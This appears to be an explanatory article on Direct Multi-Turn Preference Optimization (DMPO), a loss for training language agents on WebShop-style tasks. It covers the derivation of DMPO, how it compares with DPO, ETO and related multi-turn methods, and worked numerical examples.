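# Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization (DMPO) for language agents

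## How language agents are trained from good and bad trajectories

Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization (DMPO) is a loss function for training language models to act as agents. A loss function is the quantity that training reduces. This one compares a better and a worse attempt at the same task, and it falls as the model comes to favor the better one. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* to fix an older loss, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO was designed for single answers, but others had since applied it to long sequences of actions.

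### A purchase in five turns

A language agent is a language model that works on a task by issuing commands to an environment, such as a website or a code base, and reading what comes back. Shi and colleagues used environments including WebShop, a mock shopping site that Yao, Chen and colleagues presented in *WebShop* (2022). They scraped 1.18 million products from Amazon and had crowd workers write 12,087 shopping instructions. The agent can type a query on the search page and click a button on any other page. The same command on the same page always leads to the same next page.

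Shi and colleagues show how two agents, trained with different losses, responded to an instruction to buy green modern velvet dining chairs for less than 200 dollars. The first agent searches for the chairs, opens a listing, picks emerald green, picks the set of four and clicks the buy button. It takes five actions and gets a reward of 1.0. The second agent types the same query, opens a different listing, chooses a quantity and buys. It takes four actions and gets a reward of 0.33 because the product exceeds the price limit.

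WebShop computes the reward only when the agent buys a product. It counts how many of the requested attributes and options the product has, adds one if the price is within the limit, and divides by the total number of requirements. It then multiplies the result by a score for whether the product is the right type. Suppose a buyer wants waterproof sneakers with soft soles, in black and blue, for under 90 dollars. That makes four requirements, so a pair that meets all of them except color gets a reward of 3/4. The reward depends on the product, not on the agent's reasoning. In the successful chair purchase, the agent wrongly describes a price of 173.99 dollars as slightly over its budget but still receives the full reward.

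Researchers usually formalize this as a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Shi and colleagues take the state $s_t$ to be the entire text so far, because the agent needs the instruction and its memory of what it has already looked at, as well as the page on the screen. The action $a_t$ is whatever the model writes at turn $t$, including its reasoning, and the observation $o_t$ is the environment's response. Appending both to $s_t$ gives $s_{t+1}$. A turn is one action and the observation that follows it. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and its length $T$ is the number of turns. The model is the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each possible action in each state.

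Ordinary preference tuning of a chatbot is the special case $T=1$. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) formalizes it as an episode that ends after the model gives one response.

### Copying an expert

Training normally starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which roboticists call behavioral cloning. The model learns to reproduce the actions in a set of expert trajectories:

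$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The loss counts only the agent's own words, so the model isn't trained to write the instruction or the web pages it reads. For WebShop, *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used 1,938 training tasks with expert trajectories that average 4.9 turns. A few of these trajectories came from people, and the rest were GPT-4 attempts that earned a reward above 0.7.

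The trouble is that every state in such data is one that an expert reached. An agent that opens a bad listing may have no example of anyone backing out of one, so a second mistake becomes more likely, and then a third. These are compounding errors, and the theory of them is older than language agents. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the classic bound, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell restated in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). Let each turn cost between 0 and 1, let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner departs from the expert $\pi^*$ in a state taken from the expert's own trajectories. Then

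$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon .$$

The bound has one factor of $T$ because the learner can make a mistake at any of $T$ turns, and another because one mistake can spoil all the remaining turns. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the extra loss is at most 0.25 over five turns but can reach 25 over fifty, half of the worst possible total. Some problems are this bad, so no tighter bound holds in general. In DAgger, the remedy from Ross and colleagues, the learner acts, the expert shows what it would have done in the states the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers too. This requires an expert that can be queried during training.

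The bound is a worst case, though. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later proved that when cloning uses the logarithmic loss, as SFT does, the number of expert trajectories needed does not have to grow with the length of the task. This holds if the total reward stays within a fixed range and the class of policies contains the expert and is not too complex. WebShop meets the first condition, but it is much less clear whether a 7-billion-parameter model can represent GPT-4's way of shopping, as the second requires.

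There is also direct evidence of drift, mostly from software agents with far longer trajectories. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) measured how far the histories of two models fine-tuned on an expert's bug-fixing trajectories were from the expert's at each turn. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang et al., 2026) measured how much an SFT agent's word choices diverged from its teacher's in states the agent itself had reached. The divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose slowly to 0.126 as training on expert data continued. With a DAgger-style method, it stayed near 0.10.

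An agent's own errors also stay in its state, because the state is the whole history. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models are more likely to err when their context contains their earlier mistakes, though thinking before answering reduces this effect. Compounding errors are therefore a real problem in long tasks. The case is weaker for WebShop, because a typical purchase ends before the distance that Lauffer and colleagues measured starts to rise. This comparison is only rough, since their measurements come from bug fixing, which differs from shopping.

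### DPO for a single answer

Unlike SFT, preference methods can learn from bad attempts, and DPO is the simplest of the well-known methods. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) developed it for the single-turn case, where each prompt $x$ has a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose").

They start from the objective that reinforcement learning from human feedback already used. The policy should earn a high reward without straying far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model after SFT:

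$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, the model could start producing text on which the reward estimate is no longer accurate, or keep repeating one high-scoring answer.

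This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the reference policy with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to the reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again sum to one. It is optimal because writing the reward in terms of $\pi^*$ and substituting it into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$, which is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. The constant $Z(x)$, called the partition function, is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

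Next comes a link between rewards and preferences. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns a difference in reward into a probability:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%.

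Rafailov and colleagues then solve the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward, which gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

and substitute this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, maximizing the probability of the observed preferences means minimizing

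$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The log-ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ is positive if the trained policy gives the answer $y$ a higher probability than the reference does, and negative if lower. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has brought the preferred answer's log-ratio to $+2$ and the rejected one's to $-3$. The margin is then 0.5, the model's implied probability for the correct preference is 62%, and the loss is 0.47. Computing the loss requires no separate reward model, and the model does not have to generate new text during training.

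Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

### From answers to whole trajectories

Song and colleagues applied DPO to agents in Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), the method Shi and colleagues set out to improve. An agent that has been through SFT attempts every training task once, and the environment scores each attempt. Song and colleagues pair each attempt with the expert trajectory for the same task, label the one with the higher reward as preferred, and drop the pair if the rewards are equal. The expert trajectory usually scores higher, but some WebShop expert trajectories scored below 1.0, so the agent can beat them. After training on these pairs, the improved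 agent can explore again and produce new failures. Song and colleagues ran two such rounds on WebShop, and the current policy becomes the new reference at the start of each round.

For the loss, they treat a whole trajectory as if it were one long answer to the task instruction $u$. Their partition function is accordingly $Z(u)$, a sum over all trajectories that could follow that instruction. Both trajectories in a pair share the instruction, so it cancels just as $Z(x)$ did. The policy's probability for a trajectory is the product of its probabilities for the individual actions, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. Written out by turns, ETO's loss is

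$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ETO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)} \;-\; \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)}\right)\right],$$

where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected trajectories. This is trajectory-level DPO. If the two chair purchases were a training pair, the first sum would have five terms and the second four, all with the same weight.

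Weighting every action equally assigns blame imprecisely. Both chair-buying trajectories began with the same sensible query, so the mistake in the failed one came later. Training still lowers the probability of everything in the rejected trajectory, including the opening search, except where its text and history exactly match those of the preferred trajectory and the two effects cancel. Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO in effect assumes the agent goes wrong from its first action. They also tried comparing single actions instead of whole trajectories, but training became less stable, possibly because the final reward doesn't reliably indicate the quality of any one action.

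Shi and colleagues' objection is a different one and concerns the partition function. They treat each turn as a decision of its own, with its own reward and its own KL penalty, and carry over the closed-form solution with the state in the place of the prompt:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(s,a)\Big)$$

(Their paper leaves out the $\beta$ in this line.) Solving for the reward now leaves a term $\beta\log Z(s_t)$ at every turn. The two trajectories share only their initial state $s_0$, so only the first of these terms is sure to cancel. The chair buyers' histories already differ after one action, because the agents wrote different reasoning before the same query. From then on, each trajectory adds partition functions that the other lacks. Shi and colleagues conclude that $Z$ cannot cancel over many turns while the penalty applies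 to the policy, and that the DPO loss is therefore "ill-suited for multi-turn agent tasks". They instead apply the penalty to the occupancy measure, the distribution of state-action pairs that the agent visits, because it needs only one normalizing constant for all states.

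## How the DMPO loss is derived and what it computes

### Constraining where the agent goes

For a policy $\pi$ and an attempt of $T$ turns, Shi and colleagues define the occupancy measure as

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \frac{P_0(s,a)+\gamma P_1(s,a)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}P_{T-1}(s,a)}{N_T}, \qquad N_T = 1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at turn $t$ and takes action $a$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives each later turn less weight. Dividing by $N_T$ makes the values sum to one, so $d^\pi$ is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. With $\gamma=0.9$ and five turns, the turns carry 24%, 22%, 20%, 18% and 16% of the total weight. If a shopping agent opens with a particular query in half its attempts, that query in the opening state has an occupancy of 0.12.

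Shi and colleagues take the idea of constraining this quantity from imitation learning, where it serves as a remedy for the compounding errors of SFT. Several imitation-learning methods, going back to work by Abbeel and Ng in 2004, train the learner to match the expert's whole occupancy measure:

$$\min_{\pi}\; D\big(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{E}\big),$$

where $d^E$ is the expert's occupancy measure and $D$ is some measure of distance between distributions. Unlike in SFT, the states that the learner itself reaches now count. Suppose the agent opens a bad listing and keeps clicking around in it. Each further turn there adds weight to pairs that the expert never visits, so the distance grows. If the state is just the page on the screen, going back to the search results stops that growth. The constraint thus favors actions that return the agent to the expert's path, even from a state that no expert trajectory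 contains.

DMPO borrows the constraint but measures distance from the reference policy, which is the model after SFT, rather than from the expert.

### One constant instead of many

The new objective replaces the penalty on the policy with a penalty on the occupancy measure:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[d^{\pi}(s,a)\,\|\,d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big],$$

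with $d^{\text{ref}}$ for the occupancy measure of the reference policy. This has the same form as the single-answer objective behind DPO, except that a state-action pair stands where the answer stood. The same algebra gives the solution:

$$d^{*}(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(s,a)\Big), \qquad Z=\sum_{s,a}d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(s,a)\Big).$$

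The values of $d^{*}$ sum to one over all state-action pairs, not within each state, so the many $Z(s)$ are replaced by a single $Z$ that is the same at every turn of every trajectory. Shi and colleagues concede that for some rewards there may be no policy with exactly this distribution, and they regard the loss as an approximation.

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)} + \beta\log Z.$$

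The next step needs a preference model for whole trajectories. Shi and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry model to discounted returns, meaning the sum of a trajectory's rewards with each later one discounted:

$$p(\tau^w \succ \tau^l\mid s_0) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\gamma^t r(s^w_t,a^w_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\gamma^t r(s^l_t,a^l_t)\right).$$

Substituting the expression for the reward puts a $\beta\log Z$ into every term of both sums. In a trajectory of $T$ turns these add up to $\beta\log Z\,(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. They cancel if both trajectories have the same length. Otherwise the margin keeps a leftover term:

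$$\beta\log Z\;\frac{\gamma^{T_l}-\gamma^{T_w}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a preferred trajectory of five turns and a rejected one of eight, the leftover is $-1.6\,\beta\log Z$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so $\beta\log Z$ does too. The leftover can therefore lower the margin by as much as 1.6, a large bias given that the total reward for a perfect purchase is 1.

To remove it, Shi and colleagues multiply each trajectory's return by $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma^{T})$, which is $1/N_T$, with $T$ set to that trajectory's own length. The weights on the rewards then sum to one, so each trajectory contributes exactly one $\beta\log Z$, and these terms cancel in the subtraction. The preference model now compares discounted averages of the per-turn rewards instead of discounted totals. SimPO, another variant of DPO, had already used length normalization with good results but no theoretical explanation,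 and Shi and colleagues offer their derivation as one. Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025), who present a related method for conversational agents in *SDPO*, dispute both the extra discounting and the normalization.

With $Z$ gone, the loss compares a score $\Phi$ for each of the two trajectories:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\Phi(\tau^w)-\Phi(\tau^l)\big)\Big], \qquad \Phi(\tau)=\frac{\beta}{N_T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\log\frac{d^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\text{ref}}(s_t,a_t)}.$$

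Shi and colleagues print the ratios in this loss without the logarithm. That must be a slip, because their reward formula includes the logarithm and their gradient is correct only with it.

### From occupancy to action probabilities

Nobody can compute $d^{\pi_\theta}$ directly, because it depends on how the environment responds. But the loss needs only a ratio of two occupancies. Since the state contains the entire history, a given pair can occur at only one turn and in only one way. Leaving out the normalizing fraction, its occupancy is the discount times the probability of everything that led up to it:

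$$d^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) \;\propto\; \gamma^t\,P(s_0)\left[\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_k\mid s_k)\,P(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k)\right]\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The trained policy and the reference policy face the same environment. In the ratio, the discount, the probability of the initial state and all the transition probabilities cancel, leaving only the probabilities of the agent's own actions. Write $\rho_t$ for the log-ratio of turn $t$, that is, $\log[\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)]$. Then

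$$\log\frac{d^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\text{ref}}(s_t,a_t)} = \rho_0+\rho_1+\dots+\rho_t .$$

The product in the paper stops one action too early and leaves out $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, and Kong and colleagues give it in the same form. Taken literally, this form would give the last action of every trajectory a weight of zero, so the click that completes a purchase would never affect the loss. But the paper's final formula gives that action a positive weight.

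Shi and colleagues go straight from here to the final loss. The step they skip is an exchange of two sums, which is easiest to see with three turns. The occupancy log-ratios are $\rho_0$ at the opening turn, $\rho_0+\rho_1$ at the next and $\rho_0+\rho_1+\rho_2$ at the last, with discounts $1$, $\gamma$ and $\gamma^2$. The opening action therefore appears three times, with a total weight of $1+\gamma+\gamma^2$. The middle action gets $\gamma+\gamma^2$, and the last gets only $\gamma^2$. In general,

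$$\frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\sum_{k=0}^{t}\rho_k \;=\; \sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\rho_k\;\frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{t=k}^{T-1}\gamma^t \;=\; \sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\frac{\gamma^k-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma^T}\,\rho_k .$$

Renaming $k$ as $t$ gives the DMPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\,\rho^w_t - \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\,\rho^l_t\right)\right], \qquad \phi(t,T)=\gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

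This is ETO's loss with a weight on every turn. The weight $\phi(t,T)$ is the share of the occupancy that falls on turn $t$ and all later turns. Earlier actions get more weight because they influence every state that follows, and the first action always has a weight of 1. Like trajectory-level DPO, the loss requires only the two models' probabilities for the recorded actions.

DMPO gives every word in a turn the same weight. A turn's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its words, including those in the agent's reasoning, so the normalization corrects for the number of turns but not for their length.

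### Two published formulas for the weight

Shi and colleagues published the paper at the EMNLP conference in November 2024 and have revised it since. The revision of December 2024 gives the weight without the factor $\gamma^t$:

$$\phi_{\text{old}}(t,T)=\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

The current version, from February 2025, includes the factor $\gamma^t$, but the older formula without it is still in circulation. Kong and colleagues cite the conference proceedings and give the older formula, which suggests that the conference paper also omits the factor.

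Only the current formula follows from the derivation. The older one would result if the discount restarted at each action, so that the inner sum ran over $\gamma^{t-k}$ instead of $\gamma^t$. The table shows both formulas for a five-turn trajectory.

| Discount factor | Formula | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ | $t=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma\to 0$ | current | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\gamma\to 0$ | older | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
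| $\gamma=0.5$ | current | 1 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| $\gamma=0.5$ | older | 1 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| $\gamma=0.9$ | current | 1 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| $\gamma=0.9$ | older | 1 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| $\gamma\to 1$ | both | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At $\gamma=0.9$ the difference is modest, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 both formulas tend to $(T-t)/T$, which declines linearly. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the current formula ignores every action after the first, so the loss becomes single-turn DPO on that action. The older formula weights all turns equally in this limit and gives trajectory-level DPO, the loss that DMPO was meant to improve on. Shi and colleagues state as a corollary that their loss reduces to single-turn DPO as $\gamma$ approaches 0, which is true only of the current formula. Interpreting an experiment that varies $\gamma$ therefore requires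 knowing which formula the code used, because lowering $\gamma$ shifts weight toward the first action under the current formula but evens out the weights under the older one.

The formulas also treat long trajectories differently. With $\gamma=0.9$ and fifty turns, the weights add up to 9.7 under the current formula, 41.3 under the older one, and 50 under trajectory-level DPO. The current and older formulas include the same normalizer, but only the current one limits the total weight of a very long failed trajectory. Its total can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here, while the older total keeps growing with length.

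The current formula also has a drawback, which is that the last of five actions can get at most a fifth of the first action's weight, whatever the value of $\gamma$. If an agent searches sensibly, opens the right listing and then picks the wrong size just before buying, DMPO puts most of its weight on the actions that were fine.

### A worked example

Suppose the preferred trajectory is a purchase in five turns, and in the rejected one the agent opens a poor listing and then clicks back and forth until its eighth turn. Partway through training, the log-ratios (invented for this example) are

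- preferred: $+0.2,\ +0.5,\ +1.0,\ +0.5,\ +0.2$
- rejected: $-0.2,\ -0.5,\ -1.0,\ -1.0,\ -1.0,\ -1.0,\ -1.0,\ -1.0$

The trained policy already assigns higher probabilities to the good actions than the reference policy does, and lower probabilities to the bad ones. With $\gamma=0.9$, the current weights for the eight-turn trajectory are 1, 0.82, 0.67, 0.52, 0.40, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.08. The weighted sum of the log-ratios is 1.32 for the preferred trajectory and $-2.74$ for the rejected one. The difference is 4.06, so with $\beta=0.1$ the margin is 0.41. The next table compares this result with those from the other two weightings.

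| Weighting | Preferred | Rejected | Margin | Implied probability of the correct preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO, current formula | 1.32 | −2.74 | 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 |
| DMPO, older formula | 1.56 | −3.79 | 0.54 | 63% | 0.46 |
| Trajectory-level DPO | 2.40 | −6.70 | 0.91 | 71% | 0.34 |

Trajectory-level DPO has the lowest loss largely because the rejected trajectory is long. The last three turns of that trajectory, all aimless clicking, make up 45% of its score under trajectory-level DPO but 20% under the current DMPO formula. A model trained with trajectory-level DPO can therefore lower its loss a good deal by learning not to click back and forth, while under DMPO the early choices matter more. We can't judge which method trains the better agent by comparing their losses, since each loss measures something different.

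### What each update does

The gradient shows how a training step changes the model. In terms of the turn weights, a trajectory's score is $\Phi(\tau)=\beta\sum_t\phi(t,T)\rho_t$, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\big(\Phi(\tau^l)-\Phi(\tau^w)\big)\,\beta\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)-\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)\right)\right].$$

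As in DPO, each update favors the preferred trajectory over the rejected one and gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The weight is $\sigma(\Phi(\tau^l)-\Phi(\tau^w))$, the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong preference. It is 0.40 in the example and would be 0.60 if the two scores were swapped.

DMPO adds the turn weight $\phi$ inside the sums. In the example, the gradient coefficient on the log-probability of the opening action in the preferred trajectory is $0.1\times 0.40\times 1=0.040$. For the final click it is 0.0064, about a sixth as much.

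When two trajectories of different lengths begin identically, the pushes on their shared actions cancel exactly in trajectory-level DPO. In DMPO, they cancel only for the first action, whose weight is 1 at any length. The second action has a weight of 0.76 in a five-turn trajectory and 0.82 in an eight-turn one. Suppose both agents opened the same listing after the same query, with the same reasoning. As a side effect of the weighting, DMPO would make that action slightly less likely if the preferred trajectory were the shorter one and slightly more likely if it were the longer one, regardless of whether opening the listing was a good idea.

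### The training pipeline

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) released their code under the title *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agent*. One script fine-tunes and evaluates an SFT model, builds the preference data, and then trains and evaluates the DMPO model. The user supplies a dataset, a base model and a place to save the result. A second script does the same for Mistral models.

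In the experiments, Shi and colleagues used two open-weight base models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They first trained each model on expert trajectories in batches of 64. The trained model then attempted the training tasks, and its attempts were used as the rejected trajectories. The expert trajectories were always preferred, whereas in ETO the agent's attempt is preferred if it earned a higher reward.

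In many of the failed attempts, the model repeated an action or produced meaningless words. Shi and colleagues built two kinds of training data to see how much this mattered. Their "noisy" setting uses these degenerate trajectories as the rejected examples, while the "clean" setting removes them and uses the remaining attempts.

For the DMPO stage, the researchers used batches of 32 on eight Nvidia A100 processors. They tried $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.9, plus 0.99. The choice of formula for the weight $\phi$ matters a great deal over much of the $\gamma$ range. At $\gamma=0.1$, the current formula gives the second of five actions a weight of 0.10, while the older one gives it almost 1. The repository's README doesn't give a formula for $\phi$, so anyone who reruns the experiments should check whether the loss function in the code includes the factor $\gamma^t$.

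## Whether the derivation holds, and how other multi-turn losses treat the same problem

### Z cancels if the agent plans ahead

Shi and colleagues reject the ordinary policy penalty because it leaves a partition function at every turn. Their argument starts from the formula $\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp(r(s,a)/\beta)$, which is correct for a single-turn task. Over several turns, it describes an agent that considers only the reward of its next action. WebShop gives no reward before the purchase, so this agent would search and open listings exactly as the reference policy does and improve only its last click.

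An agent that maximizes its total reward must also consider where an action leads. Let $V(s)$, the value of a state, be the highest expected total of future rewards minus KL penalties from $s$ onward, with $V=0$ once the task is over. In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible result, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big[r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big]\Big).$$

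Every state still has its own partition function, since $V(s_t)$ is $\beta$ times its logarithm. But the value of the next state now enters with the opposite sign. Writing $\rho^*_t$ for the log-ratio of the optimal policy and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\beta\rho^*_t+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1}).$$

In the sum over a whole trajectory, every value except $V(s_0)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, or is zero:

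$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)=\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\rho^*_t+V(s_0).$$

Both trajectories in a pair start from $s_0$, so $V(s_0)$ cancels in the comparison, whatever their lengths. What remains is trajectory-level DPO.

This derivation comes from Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*. They treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. The environment only appends the token to the text, so it is always deterministic. They suggest that DPO on full trajectories could train web agents too. Shi and colleagues cite the paper, but only as a reason to try token-by-token training in future work.

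A small invented example shows the cancellation. Let $\beta=1$, and let the reference policy either open listing A or buy item B, each half the time. Buying B ends the task with a reward of 0. On A's page, the reference policy picks the right color half the time, for a reward of 1, and otherwise gets 0. The value of A's page is $\log\frac{e+1}{2}=0.62$, and the value of the starting state is 0.36. The optimal policy opens A 65% of the time and then picks the right color 73% of the time. Its log-ratios are $0.26$ and $0.38$ for the two turns of the successful attempt, and $-0.36$ for buying B. Summed over each attempt, the log-ratios differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do, even though the attempts have different lengths. The single-turn formula would leave the opening choice at 50-50.

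The example also shows that blame can differ between turns even when the loss weights them equally. At the optimum, $\beta\rho^*_t$ measures how much an action improves the agent's prospects, which can vary from turn to turn. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained by DPO to summarize Reddit posts. When they altered a correct summary to give the wrong salary and job level, the model's log-ratios changed mainly at those words. The model had learned this from comparisons of whole answers, though this is one hand-picked case.

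### What random environments add

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, extended the argument to agents that receive observations from outside. Their agents solve mathematics problems by writing code and reading its output. If the environment can respond at random, the sum of rewards contains one more term:

$$C=\sum_{t=0}^{T-2}\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

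The term $C$ measures luck, as the value of the states the agent reached minus the average value of those it might have reached. For most of the paper's problems, the code's output depends only on what the agent has written, so $C=0$. The resulting loss, multi-turn DPO (M-DPO), is the same as ETO's, but now has a proof. Repeated rounds of M-DPO training raised a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's score from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set.

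Suppose products in a shop sell out at random, and two agents take the same actions but only one finds the item in stock. Their rewards differ, but the shared actions contribute nothing to the margin, so the loss attributes the difference to whatever the agents did afterwards. Xiong and colleagues accept that M-DPO is biased in such cases. One could correct this by training a second network to estimate the values and subtracting an estimate of $C$ from each comparison, but they leave this to future work.

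WebShop is deterministic, so Shi and colleagues' main objection to trajectory-level DPO does not hold there. Their own definition of the task makes the next state a function of the current state and action. But the proof assumes ideal data, in which preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pairs in which the expert always wins do not follow it, so the proof does not show which loss trains the better agent.

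*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) handles randomness by learning online, using a method called Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO). The current policy generates two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model compares the results. A value network estimates how well a conversation is likely to turn out from each state, and the policy shifts toward actions that improve on this estimate. MTPO doesn't require a deterministic environment or the Bradley-Terry model. Shani and colleagues prove that a version that stores a separate probability for every state and action converges to a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats on average after accounting for the KL penalties. MTPO requires the agent to keep generating conversations during training, whereas DMPO can learn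 from a fixed set of pairs.

### What the occupancy penalty does when no state recurs

Shi and colleagues chose the occupancy penalty because it can guide an agent back to the expert's path after a mistake. This is possible only if different routes can lead to the same state. In DMPO the state is the entire text so far, so a wrong click stays in it for the rest of the attempt. An agent that backs out of a bad listing sees the same search results again, but its state now includes the detour and can't match any state in an expert trajectory without that detour.

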